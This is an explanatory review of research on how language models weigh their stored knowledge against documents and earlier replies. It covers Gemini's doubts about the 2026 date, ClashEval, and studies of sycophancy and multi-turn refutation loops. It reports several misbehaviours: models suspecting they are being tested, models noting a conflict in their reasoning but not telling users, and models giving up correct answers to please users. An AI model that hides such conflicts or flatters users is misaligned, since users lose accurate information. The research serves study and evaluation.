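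The other 9,266 Gemini responses must also contribute to the model's doubt about the date. They may contain mild doubts that the automatic check missed. Alternatively, the model may infer from all the responses together what sort of assistant would have written them, and an assistant that writes like Gemini is one that doubts the date. The team calls this a persona explanation. It could not tell which explanation is right. The team considers the smooth rise with random mixing mild evidence for the persona explanation, but many mild doubts would probably produce a smooth rise too.

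On either account, deleting the responses leaves the model with no direct examples of how to treat a date, so it generalizes from the remaining responses. Replacing them gives it direct examples of the opposite behavior, and in this experiment those examples outweighed more than 9,000 others.

So it is probably better to rewrite the examples than to remove them, and the team's results suggest that few need rewriting. The difficulty is finding a teacher model that handles dates well. An older Gemini that wrote examples for a newer one could pass the habit on, perhaps in a weaker form. DeepMind suggests that it may be easier to first train one model to behave as desired, for instance through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good responses, and then use it as the teacher.

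This evidence is limited. The post is an informal research update, and the team appears to have run each mixture once. All the swaps used Olmo's prompts. The team has not yet tried replacing responses within Google's own SFT data, where a real repair would have to work. It also did not report whether the replacements made anything else worse.

### Fiction, tests and planted instructions

None of this explains why Gemini's doubts involve satire, simulations and tricks. A common suggestion is that text written before 2025 mentions 2026 mostly in fiction and forecasts, so a plain news report from 2026 resembles a story. That is plausible, but DeepMind's study didn't count such texts. If they do have this effect, the model would have learned it in pretraining, and the swaps show that pretraining alone is not enough to make Gemini 3 Flash express the doubt.

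There is better evidence that pretraining gives models a sense of what year it is. In August 2026 van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this without asking for the date. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", with many different years in place of 1960, and looked at the next verb. A model that takes a year to be past should continue with "was" or "were", and otherwise with "is", "are" or "will". They define the *associative current year* as the first year y for which

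P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

Across 13 pretrained models, this year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. The year a model states when asked can be different. In the Olmo 2 models, it was erratic before SFT, averaging between 2011 and 2016, and was consistently 2023 afterwards.

The year a model states and the year its verbs imply are also hard to change together. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the system prompt, the stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the implied year did so in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years brought the implied year to the target in only one of eight models.

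An older Gemini model illustrates this split. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model correctly gives the date as 3 April 2025 while reviewing a long document. It then writes that the document is wrong to describe the Southern California fires of January 2025 as past, because they are in the future "relative to our current date". The stated date changed what the model wrote about the present but not how it read a sentence about January. The same may have happened in February 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro had the right date in its prompt and treated it as a sign that it was being tested.

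The link to Gemini is an inference, since van Adrichem and colleagues tested small open models, and their task of choosing a verb is much simpler than judging a news report. Still, the two studies are consistent. The implied year seems to lag behind the real one in any model that has been out for a while, including Olmo 2, so the mismatch alone cannot explain why Gemini's outputs contain so much doubt. DeepMind's swaps suggest that SFT trains the model how to respond to the mismatch, whether by calling the document fake or simply summarizing it.

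Gemini 3's suspicion that it is being tested has more direct support, because it appears in the reasoning itself. The newsletter also reports that Gemini 3 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data. This indicates that Google trained the model on a good deal of benchmark material, and a model that has seen many tests may expect more of them.

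But DeepMind's results make this suspicion an unlikely source of date confusion. In 2,327 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. That group is three times as large as the date-related one, yet swapping its responses changed date confusion no more than the team would have expected from its size. Talk of simulations isn't quite the same as talk of tests, so the result doesn't rule the suspicion out. Still, it seems more likely that the date comes first. Gemini 2.5 noticed a year that did not fit, then considered possible reasons, including a test.

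A third suggestion is that Gemini's doubts are a side effect of training against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a document or web page. These attacks often contain strange claims about the model's situation, and a model trained to resist them might also doubt that it is 2026. There seems to be no direct evidence for or against this. DeepMind did not test a group of prompts about injected instructions.

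If the anti-injection training took place mainly through RL, a companion post makes the suggestion somewhat less likely. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests to versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The tests covered awareness of being tested, but the listed benchmarks don't include date confusion. The anti-injection training could also have been part of SFT, in which case the comparison would not reveal it.

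Gemini may be less unusual in this respect than its reputation suggests. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's study described a quick test comparing two of Google's open Gemma models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models rejected dates as false, but not much more than Qwen did.

### Later models

Google has tried to help with instructions. One of its developer templates for Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced in Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow*, includes the instruction "Remember it is 2026 this year". Google has also trained newer models on newer data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 for that model, more than a year later than Gemini 3's.

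A model with a later cutoff should be less likely to mistake early 2026 for the future, at least on subjects the newer data covers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the later Gemini 3.8 Flash model's knowledge in some domains may still stop at January 2025. The model might therefore treat one report from February 2026 as ordinary news and another from the same week as implausible, and it could not use a single cutoff date to decide which reaction to trust.

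Google has since released Gemini 4. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) lists four versions released by mid-November: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Hydrogen, the free version, runs the AI features in Google Search, so any remaining date confusion would affect many people. Google does not appear to have published date-confusion scores for any of the four. Repeating the test with the original 800 prompts might be inconclusive, because some of the documents could now fall before a new model's cutoff. Documents from after the cutoff would be a fairer test.

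The test would also need some documents with false dates. As DeepMind describes it, every prompt concerns a document dated 2026, and any skepticism about the year counts against the model. A model that accepted whatever date it read would get a perfect score, but it would also accept a forged report dated 2031.

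## ClashEval: when a document overrides what the model already believes

A model that accepts every document gives up correct answers whenever a document contradicts them, which is the opposite of Gemini's mistake. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both mistakes on the same questions. All six models it tested gave up correct answers far more often than they held on to wrong ones.

### How the experiment worked

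Wu and colleagues collected web pages on six subjects: drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote a question and answer for each page and quoted the excerpt that contained the answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin, a bladder drug. After filtering, nearly 1,300 questions remained.

Each model first answered with no document, which gave its *prior* answer. It then answered with the excerpt in its input, either unaltered or with a false answer in place of the true one. For doses, records and news, ten false versions replaced the correct number with that number multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 10. False dates differed from the true ones by up to 100 years, in steps of 20. Names and places had three levels of alteration, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

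The team also measured how confident a model was in its prior. A model gives each token of its answer a probability, and averaging the logarithms of these probabilities amounts to taking their geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 therefore has a confidence of 0.6. These probabilities were available only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The measure captures how strongly a model favors an answer, not how often it is right. On the news questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.47, but it got only 9% of them right without a document.

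Wu and colleagues then defined two error rates:

- prior bias = P(final answer wrong | document right, prior wrong)
- context bias = P(final answer wrong | document wrong, prior right)

The table shows how often each model chose its prior or the document in these two situations. The rest of the time it gave a third answer.

| Model | Prior right, document false: kept prior | Prior right, document false: followed document | Prior wrong, document true: followed document | Prior wrong, document true: kept prior | Accuracy |
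|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 50.0% |

Accuracy here is the average of the two columns in which the model chose correctly. A program that always copied the document would score 50%, and Llama 3 did no better. GPT-4o was among the best at correcting its own errors, but it gave up 61% of its correct answers when the document was false.

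By this count, models rarely rejected documents the way ChatGPT did about Maduro. But the test contained little that would lead them to, since most of the facts were obscure, and GPT-4o knew fewer than half of the facts without help. The rates also don't show how often users of a real search tool get wrong answers, because most pages a search returns have not been tampered with.

A real search also returns more than one page. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. It still learned from true documents almost as well as before. Claude Opus gained less from the extra documents, and its rate of accepting a true correction fell from 90% to 78%.

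### Confidence, plausibility and startling news

Across the six subjects, a model followed the document less often when it was more confident in its prior. The fitted lines had slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At the steepest slope, 10 more points of confidence lowered the chance of following the document by 4.5 points, so going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower it by only 45 points.

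Models also followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth. How often they followed false documents varied by model, and Claude Opus did so about 30% less often than GPT-4o for the same size of change to the answer.

The oxybutynin question shows why a sensible reader would behave like this. The correct maximum is 30 mg a day. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 36 mg, which a reader could easily believe, and multiplying by 10 gives 300 mg, which looks like a misprint. Suppose the reader remembers 30 mg with confidence c. Let g be the chance that the document's figure is the true one if the memory is wrong, and r the chance that a document like this gives the true figure. If the document is wrong, let it show each of ten false figures with probability 0.1. The odds of the document being right, against the memory being right, are then

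odds = ((1 − c) × g × r) / (c × (1 − r) × 0.1)

The numbers below are invented, with g set at 0.3 for 36 mg and 0.001 for 300 mg.

| Document | Chance it is right, if c = 0.4 | Chance it is right, if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 mg, r = 0.95 | 99% | 93% |
| 300 mg, r = 0.95 | 22% | 5% |
| 300 mg, r = 0.999 | 94% | 71% |

Both regularities appear in the first two rows. The third row shows that a sufficiently reliable source can outweigh both.

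The same reasoning applies to the question of who governs Venezuela. A model trained on years of text that calls Maduro the president will have a high c. Foreign armies rarely capture presidents, so g is tiny. A true report of Maduro's capture therefore looks to the model much like a dose of 300 mg.

The comparison with a misprint is misleading here. c should fall over time, because knowing who was president in 2024 is weaker evidence about 2026. The 0.1 is also far too high, because an extra zero is a common slip but a newspaper hardly ever reports the capture of a president by accident. If the chance of that error is 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the 5% in the second row becomes 98%. A claim can be very unlikely in advance and still be credible once a careful source has made it. The main exception is deliberate forgery, as in the earlier calculation about pasted articles.

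ClashEval did little to reward models for making this distinction. Its least plausible figures were mostly ones that Wu and colleagues had falsified, so a model usually scored better by rejecting them.

Startling news may also be hard for models because it puts familiar names into unfamiliar relations. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a test in which a growing share of the names in a document were invented. The accuracy of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell until about half the names were new and then partly recovered, so models did better on a wholly fictitious document than on a half-familiar one. A report that puts Maduro in a New York courtroom is also half-familiar, though the test used invented names rather than real news.

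*Task Matters* reports that models did not always rely more on text that was more plausible, particularly when the conflict with their knowledge was explicit.

### How memory and input compete inside the network

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers that each have two main parts. The *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, which is how a number in a document can reach the answer. The *feed-forward* part then processes each position separately. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the feed-forward parts store most of a model's facts.

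Both parts add their output to the same running list of numbers. At the top of the stack, the model converts this list into a score z for every possible next token. If "36" and "30" are each a single token, then

P(36) / P(30) = exp(z₃₆ − z₃₀)

Attention heads that copy from the document raise the logit z₃₆, and feed-forward layers that recall the stored dose raise z₃₀. If one logit exceeds the other by 2, its answer is about seven times as likely. The computation is more complicated than this because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, but it does not need a separate step to decide which source to trust.

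*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes several attempts to locate the competition between documents and stored knowledge inside real models. One group traced unfaithful answers to copying heads that failed to retain information from the document and feed-forward layers that overwrote it with stored knowledge. Another identified "memory heads", which mainly support recall, and "context heads", which mainly bring in outside evidence.

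Switching off a memory head may not reliably make a model follow its documents. Fouilhé and colleagues describe later work in which heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The effects of several interventions also do not simply add up. "Memory head" seems to describe what a head did in a particular experiment, and the same head may behave differently in another.

A document can also make a model abandon an answer it knows without contradicting that answer. Jeripity Venkata recounts another experiment in which researchers put a passage before questions that six models could answer. The models abandoned their known answers in more than 60% of cases, even when the passage was unrelated to the question.

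Tang and colleagues put documents into a model's weights by training a small set of add-on weights on each document and attaching them to the feed-forward layers. Models that had both these weights and the text were more faithful to documents that contradicted their memory. This fits the idea that the feed-forward layers are one source of resistance to such documents. The remedy takes a lot of computation because every document needs its own weights, and it would train a forgery into the model as readily as a true report.

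### Newer models, old regularities

Models from 2025 and 2026 still defer heavily to documents. Jeripity Venkata asked five of them 450 factual questions, each after a single false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. GPT-5.5 could answer 62% of the questions correctly on its own, so it must have replaced nearly all of those correct answers with false ones.

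This result may reflect the prompt as much as the models, since a bare statement followed by a question invites an answer based on the statement. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time.

The effect of confidence was harder to see in Jeripity Venkata's study than in ClashEval. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how well a model knows a fact. When the models saw only the document and the question, only Llama 4 Maverick clearly resisted the document more on famous subjects. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, most of the other models did too. In that setup, Claude followed the document on 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the famous ones.

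A model has the weakest priors about events after its cutoff. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models true and false news-style passages about events before and after the cutoff, and told them to give the answer they believed correct.

| Model | Adopted the false answer, event before cutoff | Adopted the false answer, event after cutoff | Correct with a true passage, event after cutoff |
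|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |

These models usually accepted a single passage about something new, whether or not it was true. The Maduro conversation therefore looks like an exception, probably because most of the FutureBench questions cover gaps in the model's knowledge, whereas the capture contradicted a well-established part of it. The passages also named no source, so the models had little except plausibility to judge them by.

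Asking a model to check the passage was not a safe remedy. One of Lai and Huang's prompts asked for this check but also told the model to give the passage priority, and o4-mini then adopted false answers about older events 87% of the time, up from 34%. With true passages about those events, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 63%, mostly because it declined to answer.

Plausibility still matters with newer models. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions that all five could answer reliably. They put a false answer in a realistic document and asked the models for help with a task based on it, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so the warnings were mainly about errors that users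 might have noticed anyway.

In a multiple-choice version, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Similarly, Gemini 3's doubts about 2026 had appeared in its reasoning but not in its answers. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, mentioned the conflict more often in its explanations.

Models seem to ignore contrary evidence more often when a question takes several steps. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) reports that they did so 13.4% of the time on simple facts and 28.4% on questions that needed multi-step reasoning. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, also found that models often relied only on stored knowledge when they had to combine it with a new premise.

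### Does more reasoning help?

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, tested whether more computation for reasoning helps when search results are misleading. They wrote questions for which searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages, and refined the hardest 111, called Seal-0, until several models failed every attempt.

GPT-5 with search reached 43.2% on Seal-0 at its best setting. More reasoning did not reliably raise scores. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 7 questions correctly at low effort, 6 at medium and 5 at high, while the larger o3 answered 13, 19 and 16. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can amplify misleading material, but drops of one to three questions are too small to show harm.

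Adding search results to the prompt of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lowered its accuracy on a broader set of 254 questions from 22.4% to 11.0%. Accuracy on facts that never change fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, while accuracy on questions about 2025, which the model could not answer from memory, rose from zero to 5.4%. Models with a built-in search tool generally did better, so part of the problem was the crude way of pasting results into the prompt.

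Scores have since risen. LLM Stats' *Seal-0* page lists 57.4% for the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.5. But the questions have been public since 2025, and Pham and colleagues warn that newer models may have been exposed to them.

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether reasoning makes a model more or less likely to follow a document that contradicts what it already believes. *IRB* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept to correct knowledge more reliably when retrieval went wrong. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reasoning models rely more on text, which makes them more vulnerable to misleading passages. Reasoning models differ from others in more than their reasoning, so switching reasoning on and off in one model is more informative than comparing different models.

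Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested two models with thinking mode on and off, collecting about 600 answers for each setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false document in 262 answers with thinking on and 284 with it off. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it in 298 with thinking on and 286 with it off. The differences are small, but the prompt always asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the models still did some reasoning with thinking off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly found that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B treated documents containing impossible statistics almost the same as documents containing valid ones, whether thinking was on or off.

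One possible explanation is that reasoning has opposing effects. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored but cannot produce directly. That should help it resist a false document, but it could also supply more reasons to reject true news. Thinking can also help a model compare documents. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 38% of the cases where thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents without it. But reasoning adds no new evidence, and *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) warns that it can elaborate an initial error without correcting it.

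A model's written reasoning may not show whether it relied on the document or on what it already believed. Jeripity Venkata gives the example of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom a false document described as a politician. Given different instructions, Claude partly accepted this claim in one answer and rejected it in another. Both times it recalled that Seki was an astronomer, had discovered a comet and taught guitar. When it partly accepted the claim, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki.

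## Experiments on a model's own earlier answer

ClashEval recorded one answer to one document, which can show how a disagreement starts but not how it continues. Before each new reply, the software normally gives the model the whole transcript again, including its own earlier rebuttals. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, write this for a system with retrieval as

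aₜ = LLM(Hₜ, rₜ), where Hₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here each u is a user message, each a is a model reply, and rₜ is the set of documents retrieved for turn t. If replies a₁ to a₄ each reject a news report, a fifth rejection may simply be the most natural continuation of the text. Testing this explanation requires changing the model's earlier replies while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

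### Showing and hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues ran such a test in two stages. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice attributed to a second, fictitious language model and gave a final answer. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and the advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or offered no answer. The team either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

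The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions. It changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no advice, Gemma never changed it.

The team also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

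Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the effect arises because the model just copies what it wrote before. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. The effect remained when they used invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, which suggests that it is not caused only by text in the input outweighing knowledge in the weights.

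A visible answer no longer made Gemma resist correction when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. Gemma changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them, but all these models are now old. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out two limits of a design like this one. The model replies with a single letter, and every challenge also asserts a rival answer. The earlier replies in a refutation loop are paragraphs of argument, which may influence the model more than a letter does.

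### Too much weight on opposing advice

The same experiment found an error in the opposite direction. If a model has confidence c in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy q picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

c(1 − q) / (c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q)

With c = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this is 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as the rule allows. In this example, that would lower confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice raised confidence by only about 1.1 times as much as the rule allows.

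An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. Gemma still switched to such an adviser's answer more often than not when its initial confidence was below 0.77 and its earlier answer was hidden.

When the first answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice its proper effect, but the 0.21 boost partly offset it. In the example, confidence would fall by 0.34, rise by 0.21 and end at 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. Gemma's average confidence after opposing advice was also closer to correct when its answer was visible (0.09 too high) than when it was hidden (0.30 too low).

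Hiding the answer therefore made Gemma more willing to change it, but worse at judging how much weight the advice deserved. Software that deleted a model's earlier answers to stop a loop could make the model too easy to persuade. But the experiment had only one round of advice, so it can't show whether the boost grows as a model repeats its position.

### Longer conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for errors that pass from one reply to the next in real conversations. GPT-5.2 continued 150 conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and another language model checked the 729 new replies. It flagged 14.3% of them for carrying over something harmful from an earlier reply. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was that GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier approach or assumption even though the user had tried to correct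 it. In another 27 cases, GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim from an earlier reply as if it were true.

The team then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. Since the team reran only flagged cases, a few might have disappeared anyway, but the length of the conversation was evidently not the main cause. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologized that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It had not written the unrelated text, but treated it as its own because of the text's position in the conversation.

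In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's earlier replies change whether it succeeds at a task. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks such as math problems and database queries, with the details either in one message or spread over several. All five did worse when the details arrived gradually. The team then replayed the user's messages but replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged".

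On tasks that a model could only pass or fail, replacing its earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into passes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures (14.7%). Rerunning a model can change its answer even without edits, but in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing the replies raised the average score by 0.36 more than a plain rerun did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing earlier replies helped when models had to call software functions and hurt when they had to write code, probably because they needed the code they had already written.

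Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them, but it made almost no difference how recent the replaced reply was. So a system could not reliably break a loop by deleting only the latest rebuttal.

The problem persists when models use retrieval. Handa and Azad turned 750 questions into conversations in which the user reveals one clue at a time, and tested ten models with seven retrieval methods. Even when the search used all the clues revealed so far, answer quality was 11.7% lower on average than when the user asked the full question at once. Sometimes the search missed the right documents because the clues were worded differently from the original question. In other cases it found them, but the model failed to combine them into a correct answer. The retrieval method that did best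 on full questions had the largest drop in answer quality.

A model's reply may also have an advantage over a retrieved document simply because a language model wrote it. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports that models given two conflicting passages, one retrieved and one generated by a language model, strongly favored the generated one, even when the retrieved one came first. The generated passages came from several generators, so this may be a preference for machine-written text in general. If it persists in current models, a rebuttal in the transcript would have an advantage over the report it rebuts.

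*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses to models misunderstanding what the user wants, rather than to their earlier replies. That may explain part of the decline when instructions arrive in pieces, but it does not explain well why a model would understand a news report and still call it fake. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training recovered 75–100% of the loss on a math task, while four methods that left the model unchanged did little. Training can apparently change the habit, at least for incomplete instructions.

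### When the evidence for an answer is withdrawn

In the April conversation about Maduro, ChatGPT kept its conclusion while its reasons changed. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) studied almost the reverse situation, in which a model gives a correct answer and is then told that one of the reasons for it no longer holds.

In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if no candidate has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority, so the correct choice is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still correct because it has the highest score. In other versions, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

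Ten open-weight models all began with essentially perfect accuracy. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. They often dropped the conclusion along with the reason, as if withdrawing "B has priority" meant that B was ineligible. Asking them to explain briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%.

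The earlier answer had little direct influence here. When the researchers blocked the last position of the input from attending to it, accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The blocked information could still have reached the answer by other paths, so the earlier answer may still have had an indirect influence. But the result shows that a visible earlier answer does not always keep a model from changing its answer.

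Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped by only 3.2 points on average across four tasks. Fine-tuning helped much more, raising accuracy on the unchanged cases by 32 to 53 points on the task used for training. But training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the unchanged cases in the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general way of revising beliefs.

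### When models hold firm and when they give way

Users can sometimes talk a model out of a correct answer, so an earlier reply does not always make it stubborn. This tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, called *sycophancy*, is one of the best-known faults of chatbots. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) measures stubbornness and sycophancy separately. GPT-5 scored low on both in general, but at low reasoning effort it kept a wrong answer to one question in 47.5% of cases. A model can evidently have both faults, or neither, depending on the question.

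In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models 200 questions with reasoning switched off, then pushed a particular answer for three turns. When a question had a correct answer, they pushed a wrong one.

| Type of question | Conversations in which the model ended up adopting the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Easily checked facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
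| Logic puzzles where at least four clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Models gave in to the user mostly when they could not check the answer. Among the harder puzzles, they adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually failed and 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve. The team retested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. Both solved nearly all the harder puzzles and never adopted the user's answer to any of them. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition.

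These results suggest why a model can give in too easily in some cases and keep its answer when it should change it in others. If a model is confident of an outdated answer about who governs Venezuela, it checks the user's claim against that answer and doesn't change it. Extra reasoning helps with a puzzle because the prompt contains all the clues, which is not true of questions about recent news.

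Yang and colleagues found that 84% of final concessions first appeared after the user's first push. This doesn't show that an early refusal causes later ones, since the conversations in which the model was easiest to persuade would produce concessions first anyway. The user also added no new evidence between turns, unlike someone pasting one news article after another.

What the user says also makes a difference. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested objecting to an answer separately from supplying a different one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received one of several follow-up messages.

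| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, but gives no other answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a false answer | 1 | 77 |

An objection alone did more harm than good. Stating an answer was far more effective, but about as effective for false answers as for true ones. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested 17 models on medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate.

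A model that abandons its earlier answer when challenged is not necessarily better at weighing evidence than one that keeps it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models side more often with an apparently reliable source than with a user who contradicts it, which suggests they can tell some sources apart. The paper also warns that reducing sycophancy could make models less responsive to their input in general. Training a model to defer less to users might therefore make refutation loops more common.

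### Starting a new conversation

Opening a new chat to escape a loop removes the earlier rebuttals, but in experiments it rarely corrected the model's errors. Tran tested this on the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice, and asking the original question in a new chat corrected none of them. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the model always chose its most probable next token and so tended to give the same answer to the same question. In larger repeats with this and three other models, a new chat still corrected at most about 5% of such errors.

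A new chat leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Stating the correct answer in the existing conversation did help, correcting 75–95% of the 81 errors, depending on the wording. Across four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of persistent errors, while one without it corrected at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also changed as many as 70% of correct answers to wrong ones.

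A user caught in a loop should therefore probably start a new chat with the document or a request to search, rather than the question alone. Gemma's results support this, since it accepted opposing advice far more often when its first answer was hidden. But they also suggest that a model would be more likely to accept a false document in a new chat. None of these experiments gave a model the same news report both in a new chat and after several rebuttals, which would be the most direct test.

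Developers have less drastic options than deleting every earlier reply. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each one with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. But in a refutation loop, the summary might well be "The report is fabricated", which would preserve the claim that causes the problem. Kumaran and colleagues' finding about ownership suggests presenting the earlier replies as another model's work. This removed the effect for single-letter answers, but nobody seems to have tried it on a long argument about the news.

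## Testing whether cited documents support and shaped the answer

When a model accepts a correction, it often adds a link to a document. The link suggests that the document supports the new answer and that the answer came from it. An auditor can check support by reading the document, but has to run the model again with a different input to find out whether the document influenced the answer.

### Does the link lead to the right page?

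In February 2025 the Tow Center, which later investigated ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, tested eight AI search tools. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center's staff copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

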